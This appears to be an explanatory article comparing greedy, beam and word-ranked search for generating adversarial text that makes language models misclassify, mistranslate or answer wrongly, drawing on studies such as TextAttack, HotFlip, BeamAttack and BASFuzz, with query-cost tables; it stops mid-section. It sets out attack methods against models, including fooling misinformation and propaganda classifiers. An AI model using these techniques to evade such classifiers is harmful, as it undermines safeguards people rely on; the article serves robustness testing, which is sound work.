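# Beam Search versus Greedy Search for Generating Adversarial Text against Large Language Models

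## How a program searches for text that makes a model fail

Adversarial text is text changed slightly, with its meaning meant to stay the same, so that a language model gives a wrong output. Software testers produce it to find out how robust a model is before they release a product that depends on it. Even a short sentence can have billions of variants, so testers usually use a program instead of writing the text by hand. The program starts from a text the model handles correctly, makes small changes, sends the changed versions to the model and uses the answers to choose the next changes.

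Many of these programs use greedy search, which keeps only the best change at each step. Others use beam search, which keeps several partly changed texts at each step but requires more calls to the model. Researchers disagree about whether the extra texts are worth the extra calls.

*Assessing the Robustness of LLM-based NLP Software via Automated Testing* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives a harmless example from financial news analysis. ChatGPT labelled a passage negative with 91% confidence. After the researchers replaced "want" with "hope" and "debates" with "discussions", ChatGPT labelled it positive with 96% confidence.

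The model under test is the one the search is meant to make fail, which here is ChatGPT. Other terms for it in papers are "victim model" and "threat model". An edit is one change to the text, usually replacing one word with a near-synonym. A path is a sequence of edits that turns the original text into a changed one, and the path in this example has two edits.

### The four parts of a search

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which describes a software library for generating adversarial text, divides the task into four parts. The goal defines what counts as a failure by the model. The allowed edits determine how the program can change a text. Constraints rule out changed texts that differ too much from the original in meaning or grammar. The search method determines which of the remaining texts the program sends to the model and which it edits further. A researcher can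 therefore replace greedy search with beam search without changing the other three parts.

In most studies, the program replaces single words. The substitutes may come from a lexical database such as WordNet, from a word embedding, which places words used in similar contexts close together, or from a masked language model, which fills gaps in sentences. All three can produce unsuitable substitutes. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* that a synonym list often misses the sense in which a sentence uses a word, and that an ordinary embedding puts antonyms such as "fast" and "slow" near each other. The service in *perturber* (2026) makes larger edits by using a model to rewrite whole sentences, for instance by reordering clauses or translating the text into another language and back.

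Constraints are meant to filter out bad substitutes. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of search algorithms, accepted a substitute only if it had the same part of speech as the original word and automatic measures of similarity were at least 0.9. It also left stop words (very common words such as "the" and "and") unchanged and let the search edit each word only once.

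Automatic measures can miss changes of meaning that human readers notice. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) ran a beam search with substitutes from a masked language model. For each input, they chose the successful text that an automatic measure rated closest to the original. The search fooled the classifiers in about 97% of cases, but human raters judged that only 7% of a sample of these texts kept the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. If the meaning has changed, the new label may be correct, in which case the search hasn't found an error in the model. The sample was narrow, since it came from one fact-checking dataset and 96% of it targeted a classifier that its developers had already trained on adversarial text.

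### What counts as a failure

In a classification task, the model fails when its label changes from right to wrong. Xiao and colleagues skip any text that the model already mislabels, so the success rate is the share of correctly labeled texts for which the search finds a failure. Studies usually report it with the change rate, the average share of words altered in the successful adversarial texts. At the same success rate, swapping two words in each text is a stronger result than rewriting a third of it.

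A text can have several correct translations, so testers need a threshold for failure. *BASFuzz* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which presents a testing method for language-model software, counts a translation as a failure when its BLEU score drops below 0.2. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how many of a translation's words and short word sequences also occur in a reference translation, with a penalty if the translation is too short. The 0.2 threshold is a convention from earlier work on testing translation software. In one of the paper's examples, after slight changes to the wording of the input, the software translated a clause that permitted someone to terminate a contract as one that obliged them to.

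In reasoning tasks, a failure is a wrong answer to a reworded question that the model answers correctly in its original wording. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, used this definition on 677 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. They changed the characters' names, or wrote "$5" as "5 dollars", and gave both versions to three open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters. Between 28.8% and 45.1% of the pairs flipped from a right answer to a wrong one, and changing number formats caused more failures than changing names. The experiment used one fixed rewording per problem and no search, so a program that tried several rewordings of each problem should find more failures.

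A yes-or-no goal is of little help along the way, since nearly all the texts a program tries are not failures. The program needs a score, a number that shows how close a text has come. For classification, Yoo and colleagues use

score(x′) = 1 − F_y(x′),

where x′ is the changed text and F_y(x′) is the probability that the model gives to the right label y. The ChatGPT passage starts at 0.09, because the model is 91% confident in the right label, and ends near 0.96. For translation the BASFuzz team uses the negative of the BLEU score, so that a worse translation scores higher.

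An ordinary classifier outputs its probabilities directly. For a chat model, Xiao and colleagues write a prompt that asks for the label and a confidence for each possible label, to three decimal places, and the search uses whatever numbers the model returns. *LBA* (2026) deals with systems that reveal only the top label, so the search has no graded score from the model to guide it.

Each score costs a query, which is one call to the model under test. The query budget is the number of calls allowed.

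### How large the search space is

The search space is the set of all texts that the allowed edits can reach and that also satisfy the constraints. Suppose a text has W words and each word has T possible substitutes. Every word can then stay as it is or take one of its T substitutes, which makes T + 1 options per word and (T + 1)^W combinations. One of these is the original text, so Yoo and colleagues give the number of changed texts as

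(T + 1)^W − 1.

A 20-word sentence with five substitutes for each word has 6^20 − 1, or about 3.7 × 10^15, possible altered versions. At a thousand queries per second, trying them all would take roughly 116,000 years. Constraints reduce the number. If eight of the 20 words are stop words that the search may not change, the 12 remaining words allow 6^12 − 1, or about 2.2 billion, versions, which is still far too many to try on a large model for one sentence.

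A fair comparison of greedy and beam search has to use the same search space for both. Looser constraints allow more texts into the space, including more that make the model fail, so the success rate goes up whatever the search method. Yoo and colleagues complain that earlier papers often introduced a new search method and a new search space together, so nobody could tell which had produced the improvement.

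### Greedy search, beam search and ranked search

Greedy search works in rounds. In the first round, the program makes every allowed single edit to the original text, scores all the results and keeps the one with the highest score. If that text makes the model fail, the search ends. If not, the program starts another round from the text it kept. Sometimes one round is enough. In an example from Morris and colleagues, a classifier labelled a sentence from a film review positive with 99% confidence, then negative with 100% confidence after "perfect" was changed to "spotless". When the search needs several rounds and each word can change only once, it never undoes an earlier edit.

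A round of greedy search scores up to WT texts, and there are at most W rounds, so the cost is of order W²T. The exact ceiling is lower, because there is one word fewer to edit in each round. The 20-word sentence needs 100 queries in the first round, 95 in the second, 90 in the third and finally 5 in the twentieth, which adds up to 1,050. (This leaves out the one query that scores the original text, which all the methods need.)

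Beam search keeps the b best-scoring texts in each round, where b is the beam width. If b = 1, it is the same as greedy search. If b = 8, the first round differs from greedy search only in that the program keeps eight texts instead of one. In the second round, it makes every allowed edit to each of the eight and keeps the best eight of all the results. These may all be edits of the same text, since the program selects only by score.

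Beam search takes on the order of bW²T queries. With a beam width of eight, the first round on the 20-word sentence takes 100 queries because there is only one text to edit. The other 19 rounds take 7,600 queries, eight times as many as in greedy search, for a total of 7,700.

This figure includes duplicates, because two paths that make the same edits in a different order produce the same text. TextAttack's published beam search code, which has a default width of eight, does not merge these copies before it fills the beam. If the eight texts from the first round each changed a different word, the second round produces 28 texts twice. The library caches the model's answer to every text it has sent, so it does not query the model again for a copy, but the copy can still take up a place in the beam.

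Beam search dates back to Bruce Lowerre's 1976 speech recogniser, which used it to find a likely sentence among a huge number of possible ones. It later became a standard way to produce translations. In those uses, the program builds a sentence word by word and keeps the most probable beginnings. In a search for adversarial text, every candidate is already a complete text, and each step changes one of its words.

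The third method, greedy search with word importance ranking, saves queries by fixing the order of edits in advance. The program first removes each word in turn, or replaces it with a placeholder for an unknown word, and ranks the words by how much the score changes. It then goes down the list, trying all the substitutes for each word and keeping the best one, until the model fails or the list ends. The ranking takes W queries and the substitutions take at most WT, so the total is of order WT. For the 20-word sentence, that is at most 20 + 100 = 120 queries.

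The table adds the same ceilings for a sentence twice as long.

| Search method | Order of cost | Most queries, 20 words | Most queries, 40 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | W²T | 1,050 | 4,100 |
| Beam, b = 8 | bW²T | 7,700 | 31,400 |
| Greedy with word importance ranking | WT | 120 | 240 |

Successful searches usually stop well before these limits. But the limits grow with text length, which is the main reason ranked search is attractive for long texts. However, the program normally ranks the words only once, on the original text, so the ranking doesn't reflect any change an edit makes to how much the remaining words matter.

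Some rankings take more queries. One that Yoo and colleagues tested, from a method called PWWS, also depends on how much the best substitute for each word would raise the score. The program has to try every substitute before it can rank the words, so in the 20-word example the ranking alone takes 120 queries.

A program can also combine a ranking with a beam, as Fazla and colleagues and both Xiao studies do. In each round it edits only the next word in the ranking, but does so in every text it has kept. For the 20-word sentence and a fixed width of eight, this takes at most 770 queries, a tenth as many as the full beam and fewer than plain greedy search. The kept texts then differ mainly in which substitutes they use, because the ranking determines which words to change. Fazla and colleagues loosen this a little by letting the search leave a word as it is. "Beam search" in a paper's title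 can therefore mean two procedures that need very different numbers of queries, and a result for one may not apply to the other.

### Three ways to end without success

A search can come to a text that no single edit improves. If some combination of edits would still improve it, the text is a local optimum. Local optima exist because edits interact. The interaction of two edits is the difference between their effect together and the sum of their separate effects:

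interaction(a, b) = score(x_ab) − score(x_a) − score(x_b) + score(x),

where x is the current text, x_a and x_b are the texts after one edit each, and x_ab is the text after both. If all interactions were zero, edits that do not raise the score one by one could not raise it together, and there would be no local optima.

Some programs stop when no available edit raises the score. The greedy and beam procedures that Yoo and colleagues benchmarked instead take the best available edit in each round, even if it lowers the score. This can eventually lead to a higher-scoring text, but only by luck, because the score doesn't show which edits lead there. Other methods include specific steps for escaping such points, such as returning to an earlier text or accepting a worse one at random.

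The search can also run out of words to edit. If each word can change only once, a 20-word text allows at most 20 rounds, and a limit on the share of changed words ends the search sooner. At 20%, the limit used by some methods in the TextAttack library, the search ends after four edits. An unsuccessful search of this kind is weak evidence that the model is robust. A greedy search that changes all 20 words has scored about one in 3.5 trillion of the texts in the search space, and a beam search of width eight has scored about one in 475 billion. Either search may have converged prematurely, meaning that it narrowed to one region of the space before finding a failure that the allowed edits could have produced.

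Finally, the search can run out of queries, and how soon it does depends on the method as much as on the text. With a budget of 500 queries for the 20-word sentence, ranked search can go through its entire list and have 380 left. Greedy search completes five rounds and part of the sixth. Beam search with a full beam of eight spends 100 queries on the first round, needs 760 for the second, and stops about halfway through comparing texts with two edits. With 10,000 queries, all three could finish, and beam search would have tested far more texts than the others.

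## The case that greedy search commits too early

Supporters of beam search argue that greedy search tests the wrong texts because it settles on a direction after a single round. In the BASFuzz paper, Xiao and colleagues write that a search along one path "easily converges prematurely" and so misses texts that would make the model fail. They argue that keeping several paths delays choosing a direction and lets the search cover more of the space. Xiao and largely the same colleagues had already argued in their 2024 paper introducing adaptive beam search (ABS) that greedy searches often reach local optima, which limits their ability to find changes that matter.

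In *BeamAttack*, Zhu, Zhao and Wu (2023) make the same complaint and add that greedy search sometimes changes more words than necessary, which they call over-substitution. BeamAttack, ABS and BASFuzz all add other features to beam search, so the average success rates of ABS (86%) and BASFuzz (90%) don't by themselves show how much the additional paths contribute.

### How one edit can shut out a better combination

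Suppose a program can make three edits, a, b and c, each to a different word. The score is the probability the model gives to a wrong label. It starts at 0.10, and the model fails once the score passes 0.50.

| One edit | Two edits | Three edits |
|---|---|---|
| a: 0.40 | ab: 0.45 | abc: 0.48 |
| b: 0.35 | ac: 0.42 | |
| c: 0.20 | bc: 0.60 | |

Greedy search starts with a, which has the highest score of the three single edits. From there it can reach only ab and ac, and it keeps ab. Adding the last edit gives abc, which scores 0.48, and the search ends without finding a failure. It has tested every possible text except bc, which is the one of the seven that works.

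A beam of two keeps both a and b after the first round. In the second round it tries every pair, finds bc and stops. This also takes six queries, if the program queries the model only once for ab, which it can reach from either a or b.

Edit a is a bad first choice because it interferes with the other two. Edits b and c add 0.25 and 0.10 separately but 0.50 together, and adding a to them lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.48. The program cannot detect this in the first round because it has only scored the edits one at a time.

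The score on the greedy path rises in every round here, from 0.40 to 0.45 to 0.48, until the search runs out of words to edit. Xiao and Zhu both describe the problem as one of local optima, which doesn't quite fit this case. A falling score wouldn't have stopped the search either, because TextAttack's code ends an unsuccessful search only when no edits remain or the query budget runs out. After a bad first choice, greedy search therefore often continues to use edits and queries on variations of that choice.

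The search also fails because it can't undo an edit. If it could restore the original word at a, it could go from abc straight to bc, and one path would be enough. When each word can change only once, a search can reach bc only if it keeps b or c after the first round.

### Rankings that go out of date

Greedy search with word importance ranking commits even earlier, because it fixes the order of its edits before making any. If the ranking in the example is a, b, c, the search tests a, ab and abc, but never b or c alone.

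An edit can change how much the other words matter. Suppose a film review praises a "gripping" and "moving" story. Removing either adjective has little effect on the model's confidence because the other still marks the review as positive, so both rank low. Once the program has replaced "gripping", the label may depend almost entirely on "moving". But "moving" keeps its old rank, so the program edits less important words first. With no limit on the number of changes, it eventually reaches "moving" after making more changes than it needed, which is one way over-substitution can happen. If the share of changed words is limited, the search may end before it reaches "moving".

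ABS, BASFuzz and BeamAttack also use a fixed ranking, so their beams do little to delay the choice of which words to change. This can cancel the benefit of the beam in the example, where each word has only one substitute and the ranking starts with a. If a ranked beam must change every word when its turn comes, it holds only the text a after the first round, however wide it is, and can never reach bc. BeamAttack avoids this by ranking the texts from the previous round together with the new ones when it chooses which to keep. With a width of three, it holds the original text and a after the first round, and ab, a and b after the second. In the third round it edits the last word in each of these and finds bc. With a width of two, b drops out in the second round and the search fails.

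### When a beam succeeds

Suppose we add a fourth edit, d, which changes another word and scores 0.38 alone. Among the new pairs, ad scores 0.44, bd 0.41 and cd 0.30. With three or four edits, abd scores 0.46, acd 0.43 and abcd 0.47. The score of bcd doesn't matter because none of the searches below reaches it. The table shows which texts an unranked search keeps in each round.

| Round | Greedy | Beam of two | Beam of three |
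|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a (0.40) | a (0.40), d (0.38) | a (0.40), d (0.38), b (0.35) |
| 2 | ab (0.45) | ab (0.45), ad (0.44) | bc (0.60), the model fails |
| 3 | abc (0.48) | abc (0.48), abd (0.46) | |
| 4 | abcd (0.47) | abcd (0.47) | |

The beam of two now fails because d takes the place that b had before. It tests 13 of the 15 possible texts and misses only bc and bcd. In the last round the score drops from 0.48 to 0.47, but the program makes the edit anyway because no other edit is left. A beam of three keeps b and finds bc in the second round.

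In general, a beam search succeeds only if some successful combination of edits has a path on which every intermediate stage ranks within the top b of its round, where b is again the beam width. More formally, let B₀ contain only the original text, and let Bₜ be the b highest-scoring texts that are one edit away from a text in Bₜ₋₁. The search reaches a combination of k edits only if there is some order of those edits for which

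the text after the first t edits is in Bₜ, for every t from 1 to k − 1.

The finished combination doesn't need to rank high enough to stay in the beam, because the program scores every new text before discarding any and stops searching when one makes the model fail.

If a single edit is enough, greedy search finds the failure in the first round, and a wider beam can't improve on that. Two edits can be added in two orders, and three edits in six. The search can reach bc through b, which ranks third among the single edits, or through c, which ranks fourth, so the example needs a beam of three.

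The condition also shows which failures a beam is likely to find beyond those greedy search finds. A beam helps when the right first edit looks good but not quite the best, but not when every edit in the successful combination looks nearly useless alone. For example, a 20-word sentence with five substitutes per word has 100 possible first edits. If a successful pair is made up of the edits ranked 40th and 60th, a beam of eight will miss it, as greedy search does.

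A wider beam can even miss a failure that greedy search finds, because a text's rank depends on the other texts in the round. Suppose greedy search goes from p (0.40) to pq (0.42) and then to pqr (0.60), which makes the model fail. A beam of two also keeps another edit, s, at 0.39. If two of the texts that build on s score 0.46 and 0.45, they take both places in the next round, so the search drops pq and can then miss pqr. Such cases may be uncommon, but they mean that a wider beam doesn't guarantee a better result on every text.

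A beam therefore delays commitment but doesn't prevent it. Xiao and colleagues note in the ABS paper that a standard beam search can't reconsider a text once it has dropped it. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through An Improved Beam Search Algorithm* (Zhao, Ge and colleagues, 2021) compares the problem to the butterfly effect, because if the first texts in the beam are bad, the damage carries through to later rounds. Its remedy is to keep earlier texts available for further edits.

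### What HotFlip and BeamAttack found

Beam search for adversarial text is older than any of these papers. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) tested a classifier that reads news articles character by character and sorts them into four topics. An edit usually replaced one character with another. In one article, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the label from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95%). When several edits were needed, they used beam search to find changes that "work well together", as b and c do in the example above.

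HotFlip needs access to the inside of the model. It computes the gradient of the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's output is, and uses it to estimate the effect of every possible character change at once. For a sequence of three changes, the score is

score(c₁, c₂, c₃) = ∂J(x₀)/∂c₁ + ∂J(x₁)/∂c₂ + ∂J(x₂)/∂c₃,

where J is the loss, x₀ is the original text, and x₁ and x₂ are the texts after one and two changes. HotFlip computes a new gradient after each change, so its estimates don't go out of date as a fixed ranking does.

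The gradient also makes a wide beam practical. A beam of width b that makes r changes takes on the order of br gradient computations, however long the text is. Suppose an article has 200 characters, the alphabet has 70 symbols and the search may make 20 changes. A beam of ten then needs about 200 gradient computations, whereas trying every change separately would take about 2.8 million calls to the model. Still, *White-to-Black* (2019), which uses HotFlip's output to train a faster method, lists as one of HotFlip's main drawbacks that how much computation it needs depends on the search procedure.

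Using a beam of ten and changing at most 10% of the characters, Ebrahimi and colleagues fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the articles, even when they counted only errors made with at least 90% confidence. Greedy search was less effective, especially when they required high confidence. Likewise, in the a-b-c example, greedy search would succeed with ab if the score only had to pass 0.44, but at 0.50 only bc is good enough. A higher threshold leaves fewer successful texts, so the greedy path is more likely to miss all of them.

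In another experiment, Ebrahimi and colleagues produced training data quickly by choosing all the edits to a text at the start. They computed the gradient once per text and made all the most promising changes together. Training the classifier on these texts lowered the success rate of the full beam search from 98% to 69%, and they attribute most of the remaining errors to the beam search being stronger than the quick method. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of keeping several paths from the benefit of computing a new gradient after each change, so it supports the case against early commitment more than the case for a beam.

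HotFlip's results may not apply to word edits on a large language model. HotFlip ranks texts by estimates, and some of the beam's advantage may come from keeping good texts that the estimates placed too low. A search that queries the model for every text doesn't make these errors. When Ebrahimi and colleagues tried word substitutions on film reviews, under strict constraints on meaning, they found only 41 successful texts with one or two changes, or 2% of the correctly classified reviews. With so few successful texts to find, the choice of search method matters less. Most testers of commercial language models also don't have access to gradients, so a wider beam requires more queries.

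BeamAttack offers a more direct comparison for word edits. Zhu and colleagues attacked BERT, a 2018 language model that they had trained to classify film reviews, and varied only the beam width.

| Beam width | Success rate | Change rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | 89.0% | 15.5% | 101 |
| 2 | 90.6% | 15.3% | 150 |
| 5 | 91.6% | 15.1% | 313 |
| 7 | 92.3% | 15.1% | 411 |
| 10 | 92.6% | 15.1% | 516 |

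Greedy search failed on 11.0% of the reviews, and a beam of ten reduced this to 7.4%. About a third of the greedy failures were therefore due to the search rather than the model's robustness. The other two thirds may include reviews where no allowed combination of edits works and reviews where the right path ranks below tenth at some stage. Adding a second path gave the largest gain per query, raising the success rate by 1.6 percentage points for about 50 more queries. Going from seven paths to ten raised it by 0.3 points for about 105 more.

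The evidence for over-substitution is weaker. Widening the beam from one to ten lowered the change rate by only 0.4 points. This may understate the effect, because the change rate covers only successful attacks, and the reviews that only a wider beam can attack successfully probably need more edits than the rest.

Zhu and colleagues also illustrate over-substitution with a review that praises a play for the "empathy" it creates for its characters. Two greedy methods each changed three words, and one produced "an enormous smell of empathy for its eccentric". BeamAttack changed only "empathy", to "pity". But the methods drew their substitutes from different sources, so BeamAttack's smaller edit may be due as much to better candidate words as to beam search.

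A separate test suggests that the list of substitutes matters a great deal. Taking substitutes from both a word embedding and BERT, rather than the embedding alone, raised the success rate from 89.0% to 95.3% and lowered the change rate from 15.3% to 11.7%. This combination needed an average of only 140 queries per review. The paper's main result, an improvement of up to 7 points over greedy search on film reviews, includes both this gain and the gain from the beam. With the same substitutes, beam search improved on greedy search by 3.6 points and used about five times as many queries.

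## The case that one path is usually enough

The BeamAttack figures can also support greedy search. Suppose a tester can make 51,600 queries. With the beam of ten that Zhu and colleagues used, the tester can test about 100 film reviews and find about 93 failures. With greedy search, the tester can test about 510 reviews and find about 450 failures. A tester with plenty of texts therefore finds far more failures by testing more of them than by following more paths through each one.

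This argument is stronger for adversarial training than for measuring robustness. Adversarial training, which means training a model on texts that made it fail, needs many examples, and it rarely matters which texts they come from. Yoo and colleagues suggest that a faster search may be better there, even if it succeeds less often. But a tester who measures robustness on a fixed set of texts can't replace a hard text with an easier one, and every failure that greedy search misses makes the model look more robust than it is. Greedy methods are still common in such measurements. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), a benchmark of defences against adversarial text, uses TextFooler and TextBugger, which both edit the most important words first and keep only one text at a time.

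### Many failures need only one edit

Extra paths add nothing when one edit is enough, as it often is. In tests by Fazla and colleagues, the most common number of changed words in successful texts was one, for every classifier targeted. They call these texts the majority, although another count in their paper implies that single-word substitutions made up only about 36% of the 6,503 successes. Texts with four or more changes were more common for the more robust classifiers, so this argument for greedy search gets weaker as models get harder to fool.

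Fazla and colleagues also tested different beam widths against a classifier that checked 30 short passages from news articles for propaganda techniques. A beam of ten fooled the classifier on 28 passages (93%) with an average of 531 queries. A beam of 20 fooled it on all 30 with 1,334 queries. Beams wider than 20 could therefore improve only the quality of the texts, and a beam of 100 took about 16,500 queries per passage.

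This is weak evidence about greedy search, since the narrowest beam was already ten wide. The researchers also raised the number of substitutes per word as they widened the beam. When they raised both from 30 to 70, a combined score for success and similarity to the original went from 0.49 to 0.53. Raising only the number of substitutes from 30 to 70, with the width fixed at 40, increased the score by almost as much. The extra substitutes may therefore explain most of the apparent benefit of the wider beam.

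### What a beam of eight added in the 2020 benchmark

Yoo and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, changing only the search method. They attacked BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time. They used 1,000 Yelp reviews, 500 much shorter film reviews, and 1,000 sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset. For each pair, the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

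They used three search spaces, each with its own source of substitutes. The first used a version of the GloVe word embedding that keeps synonyms close together and antonyms apart. The second used HowNet, a database that labels the senses of more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 basic units of meaning. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) had already used these labels to find substitutes. The third used WordNet.

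The table gives success rates without a query limit, then the average number of queries per successful attack. The ranked search is the version that uses a placeholder to rank the words.

| Model and texts | Substitutes | Greedy | Beam of eight | Ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Yelp | GloVe | 39.5% (810) | 42.7% (5,546) | 33.2% (187) |
| BERT, Yelp | HowNet | 93.2% (3,668) | 95.6% (19,810) | 92.3% (344) |
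| BERT, Yelp | WordNet | 63.2% (1,480) | 67.3% (9,674) | 55.3% (232) |
| BERT, film reviews | GloVe | 20.6% (35) | 21.8% (175) | 17.8% (28) |
| BERT, film reviews | HowNet | 78.6% (214) | 81.2% (632) | 53.6% (58) |
| BERT, film reviews | WordNet | 59.4% (69) | 65.8% (303) | 55.6% (40) |
| BERT, SNLI | GloVe | 19.8% (7) | 20.1% (18) | 19.3% (22) |
| BERT, SNLI | HowNet | 87.3% (77) | 89.4% (125) | 85.1% (47) |
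| BERT, SNLI | WordNet | 49.6% (19) | 52.6% (49) | 47.3% (30) |
| LSTM, Yelp | GloVe | 53.0% (682) | 53.5% (4,516) | 49.3% (133) |
| LSTM, Yelp | HowNet | 98.2% (2,611) | 98.6% (13,643) | 95.2% (222) |
| LSTM, Yelp | WordNet | 80.0% (982) | 82.3% (6,240) | 75.8% (204) |
| LSTM, film reviews | GloVe | 38.4% (29) | 38.6% (127) | 35.8% (27) |
| LSTM, film reviews | HowNet | 87.6% (187) | 88.8% (427) | 81.0% (51) |
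| LSTM, film reviews | WordNet | 74.2% (59) | 76.0% (222) | 72.0% (36) |

A beam of eight beat greedy search in all 15 comparisons, but only by 2.1 percentage points on average. The smallest gain was 0.2 points, or one of the 500 film reviews, and the largest was 6.4 points, or 32 reviews. A beam of four gained 1.6 points on average, about three quarters as much as the beam of eight.

The beam of eight used between 1.6 and 6.8 times as many queries as greedy search to achieve this gain. The low ratios on SNLI suggest that many searches ended in the first round, where both methods use the same number of queries, or soon after. The ratios were highest on Yelp, where the reviews are long. With GloVe substitutes against BERT, the beam took about 4,700 more queries per success than greedy search and raised the success rate by 3.2 points.

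A small gain can still matter when greedy search rarely fails. On Yelp with HowNet substitutes, greedy search failed on 6.8% of the reviews and beam search on 4.4%. This 2.4-point difference means that about a third of the model's apparent robustness under greedy search was due to the search missing attacks that exist.

Ranked search, which ranks the words only once, had a success rate 4.9 points lower than greedy search on average. That is more than twice the loss from keeping only one path. A 25-point drop on film reviews with HowNet accounts for much of this average, but the loss is still 3.5 points without it. A tester who uses ranked search and has queries to spare might therefore do better to drop the ranking before widening the beam. This supports the complaint about early commitment, but a single path that chooses afresh in each round already avoids much of the problem.

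Yoo and colleagues also compared the methods under limits of up to 20,000 queries per text for Yelp and 3,000 for the other datasets. On both kinds of review, ranked search led when the limit was low, and greedy and beam search overtook it as the limit rose. On SNLI, ranking the words first wasn't worth the queries, because the other methods often succeeded before the ranking would have finished. With the lowest limits, even editing words in a random order did better than ranking them first.

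Beam search also changed the fewest words, though greedy search came close. The largest difference between greedy search and a beam of eight was on Yelp with WordNet substitutes against BERT, where greedy search changed 4.8% of the words, the beam 4.5%, and ranked search 9.0%. These averages cover only texts on which every method succeeded, so harder texts that only a beam could attack don't distort them. The results suggest that unnecessary substitutions come mainly from the fixed ranking.

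Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of one or two sentences, where the extra queries are manageable, and ranked search for texts of more than a few sentences. Their benchmark therefore supports following one path mainly for long texts and for attacks limited to few queries. They also suggest that the problem may be approximately submodular for transformer models such as BERT, meaning roughly that an edit helps less the more edits have already been made. This would help explain why greedy search does so well.

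The BERT and LSTM models in these experiments are tiny compared with current language models, and the researchers had trained each one for a single classification task, so the success rates don't carry over to a chat model. The difference in the number of queries may matter more now than in 2020, because a tester can run BERT cheaply on a single graphics card, while providers of commercial language models charge for use.

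### Genetic and particle swarm search

The benchmark included two methods that keep many more texts than a beam of eight. One of them, a genetic algorithm, keeps 60. In each of its 20 rounds, it combines pairs of texts into new ones, taking each word from one text or the other, and then makes the best available substitution for a randomly chosen word in each new text. It used more queries than the beam of eight in 11 of the 15 comparisons and had a higher success rate in only one. On Yelp, it usually did worse than greedy search too. Keeping many texts therefore isn't enough if the program chooses the words to edit at random.

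Particle swarm optimization also keeps 60 texts and runs for up to 20 rounds. It combines each text with the best version of that text so far and with the best text in the whole group. On average, its success rate was 1.2 points higher than the beam of eight's, but it used 6.3 times as many queries, even with one extreme case excluded.

On long reviews, though, it found many failures that greedy search missed. With WordNet substitutes against BERT on Yelp, it succeeded on 74.9% of the 1,000 reviews, using an average of about 29,000 queries per success. Greedy search succeeded on 63.2% and the beam on 67.3%, so greedy search missed at least 117 reviews on which an attack was possible.

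### When looser constraints look like better search

Constraints can affect the success rate far more than the search method does. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) examined TextFooler, which fooled BERT on 86.6% of film reviews with its original constraints. The researchers kept its search method but required closer matches in meaning and added a grammar checker, and the success rate fell to 10.6%. It fell by at least 71 points on all five datasets they tried. When they removed only the requirement that each substitute be close to the original word in embedding space, the rate on film reviews rose to 52.9%.

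Given changes of this size, a slightly looser filter could easily account for a new search method's advantage of two or three points. TextAttack's documentation page *Benchmarking Search Algorithms for Generating NLP Adversarial Examples* therefore advises against comparing published attacks "out of the box". BeamAttack's main comparison has this weakness because its beam search had a richer set of substitutes than the greedy methods.

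Differences in constraints have also made greedy search look more successful. TextFooler, which uses greedy search, had a higher published success rate than an earlier attack that used a genetic algorithm, but its constraints were looser. When *Reevaluating* tested both search methods under the same constraints, the genetic algorithm succeeded more often, both with TextFooler's constraints and with the stricter ones. However, it needed more than 40 times as many queries as greedy search.

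### How far random choices get

In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) asked whether these benchmarks require much searching. They had taken a method for attacking image classifiers and adapted it to text. It tries a few substitutes for a word, estimates which direction in the embedding space raises the score, and picks a word in that direction. The method improved so little on existing ones that they compared it with simpler procedures, including random choice.

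Their basic random method goes through the words once in random order, tries one random substitute for each, and keeps the change only if the score rises. A second version goes through the text repeatedly and may change the same word again, which the other methods in the table can't do. The team ran all the methods against BERT, first with the strict constraints of Yoo and colleagues' GloVe search space and then with no constraints. The table below shows the results for film reviews.

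| Method | Success with strict constraints | Queries | Success without constraints | Queries | Words changed without constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 20.6% | 35 | 100% | 1,112 | 9.2% |
| Beam of eight | 21.8% | 175 | 100% | 2,504 | 8.9% |
| Ranked | 17.8% | 30 | 99.6% | 154 | 16.6% |
| Random, one pass | 11.5% | 5 | 68.3% | 12 | 50.6% |
| Random, repeated | 17.3% | 15 | 98.7% | 16 | 37.5% |

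With strict constraints, repeated random choice did almost as well as ranked search and used half as many queries. On SNLI it succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 19.9% for greedy search and 20.1% for beam search. But a single random pass over the film reviews succeeded little more than half as often as greedy search, so the paper's title overstates its results. Without constraints, repeated random choice nearly always worked, but it changed about four times as many words as greedy search, so many of the resulting texts probably no longer meant the same thing.

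Random choice does well under strict constraints because there are so few substitutes to choose from. The average word in the embedding has only 0.72 neighbours that are similar enough to replace it. Most words have none, and the rest have 2.63 on average. The other constraints rule out some of these. If three words in a sentence can change and each has three substitutes, there are only 4³ − 1 = 63 changed versions, and a program could try them all. Greedy search tests up to 18 of them, so beam search can test at most 45 more.

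Berger and colleagues conclude that the benchmark tasks are too easy and the constraints too strict for meaningful research on search methods. Their conclusion also weakens the case for greedy search, because neither setting could have shown a large advantage for a beam. With strict constraints, there are few further failures for a better method to find, and without constraints, every serious search succeeds.

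The WordNet results in the 2020 benchmark are a better test because greedy search succeeded on 50% to 80% of the texts, which left room for improvement. A beam of eight gained an average of 3.5 points with WordNet, compared with 1.1 with GloVe and 1.7 with HowNet. Greedy search still found most of the failures that the beam found, but the gap was about three times as large as in the search space that Berger and colleagues examined.

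### A one-path method for large language models

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) defend following one path in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*. They argue that existing beam methods either filter substitutes too early to correct later mistakes or waste computation replacing rejected texts. They propose Adaptive Greedy Binary Search (AGBS), which builds one changed text from beginning to end.

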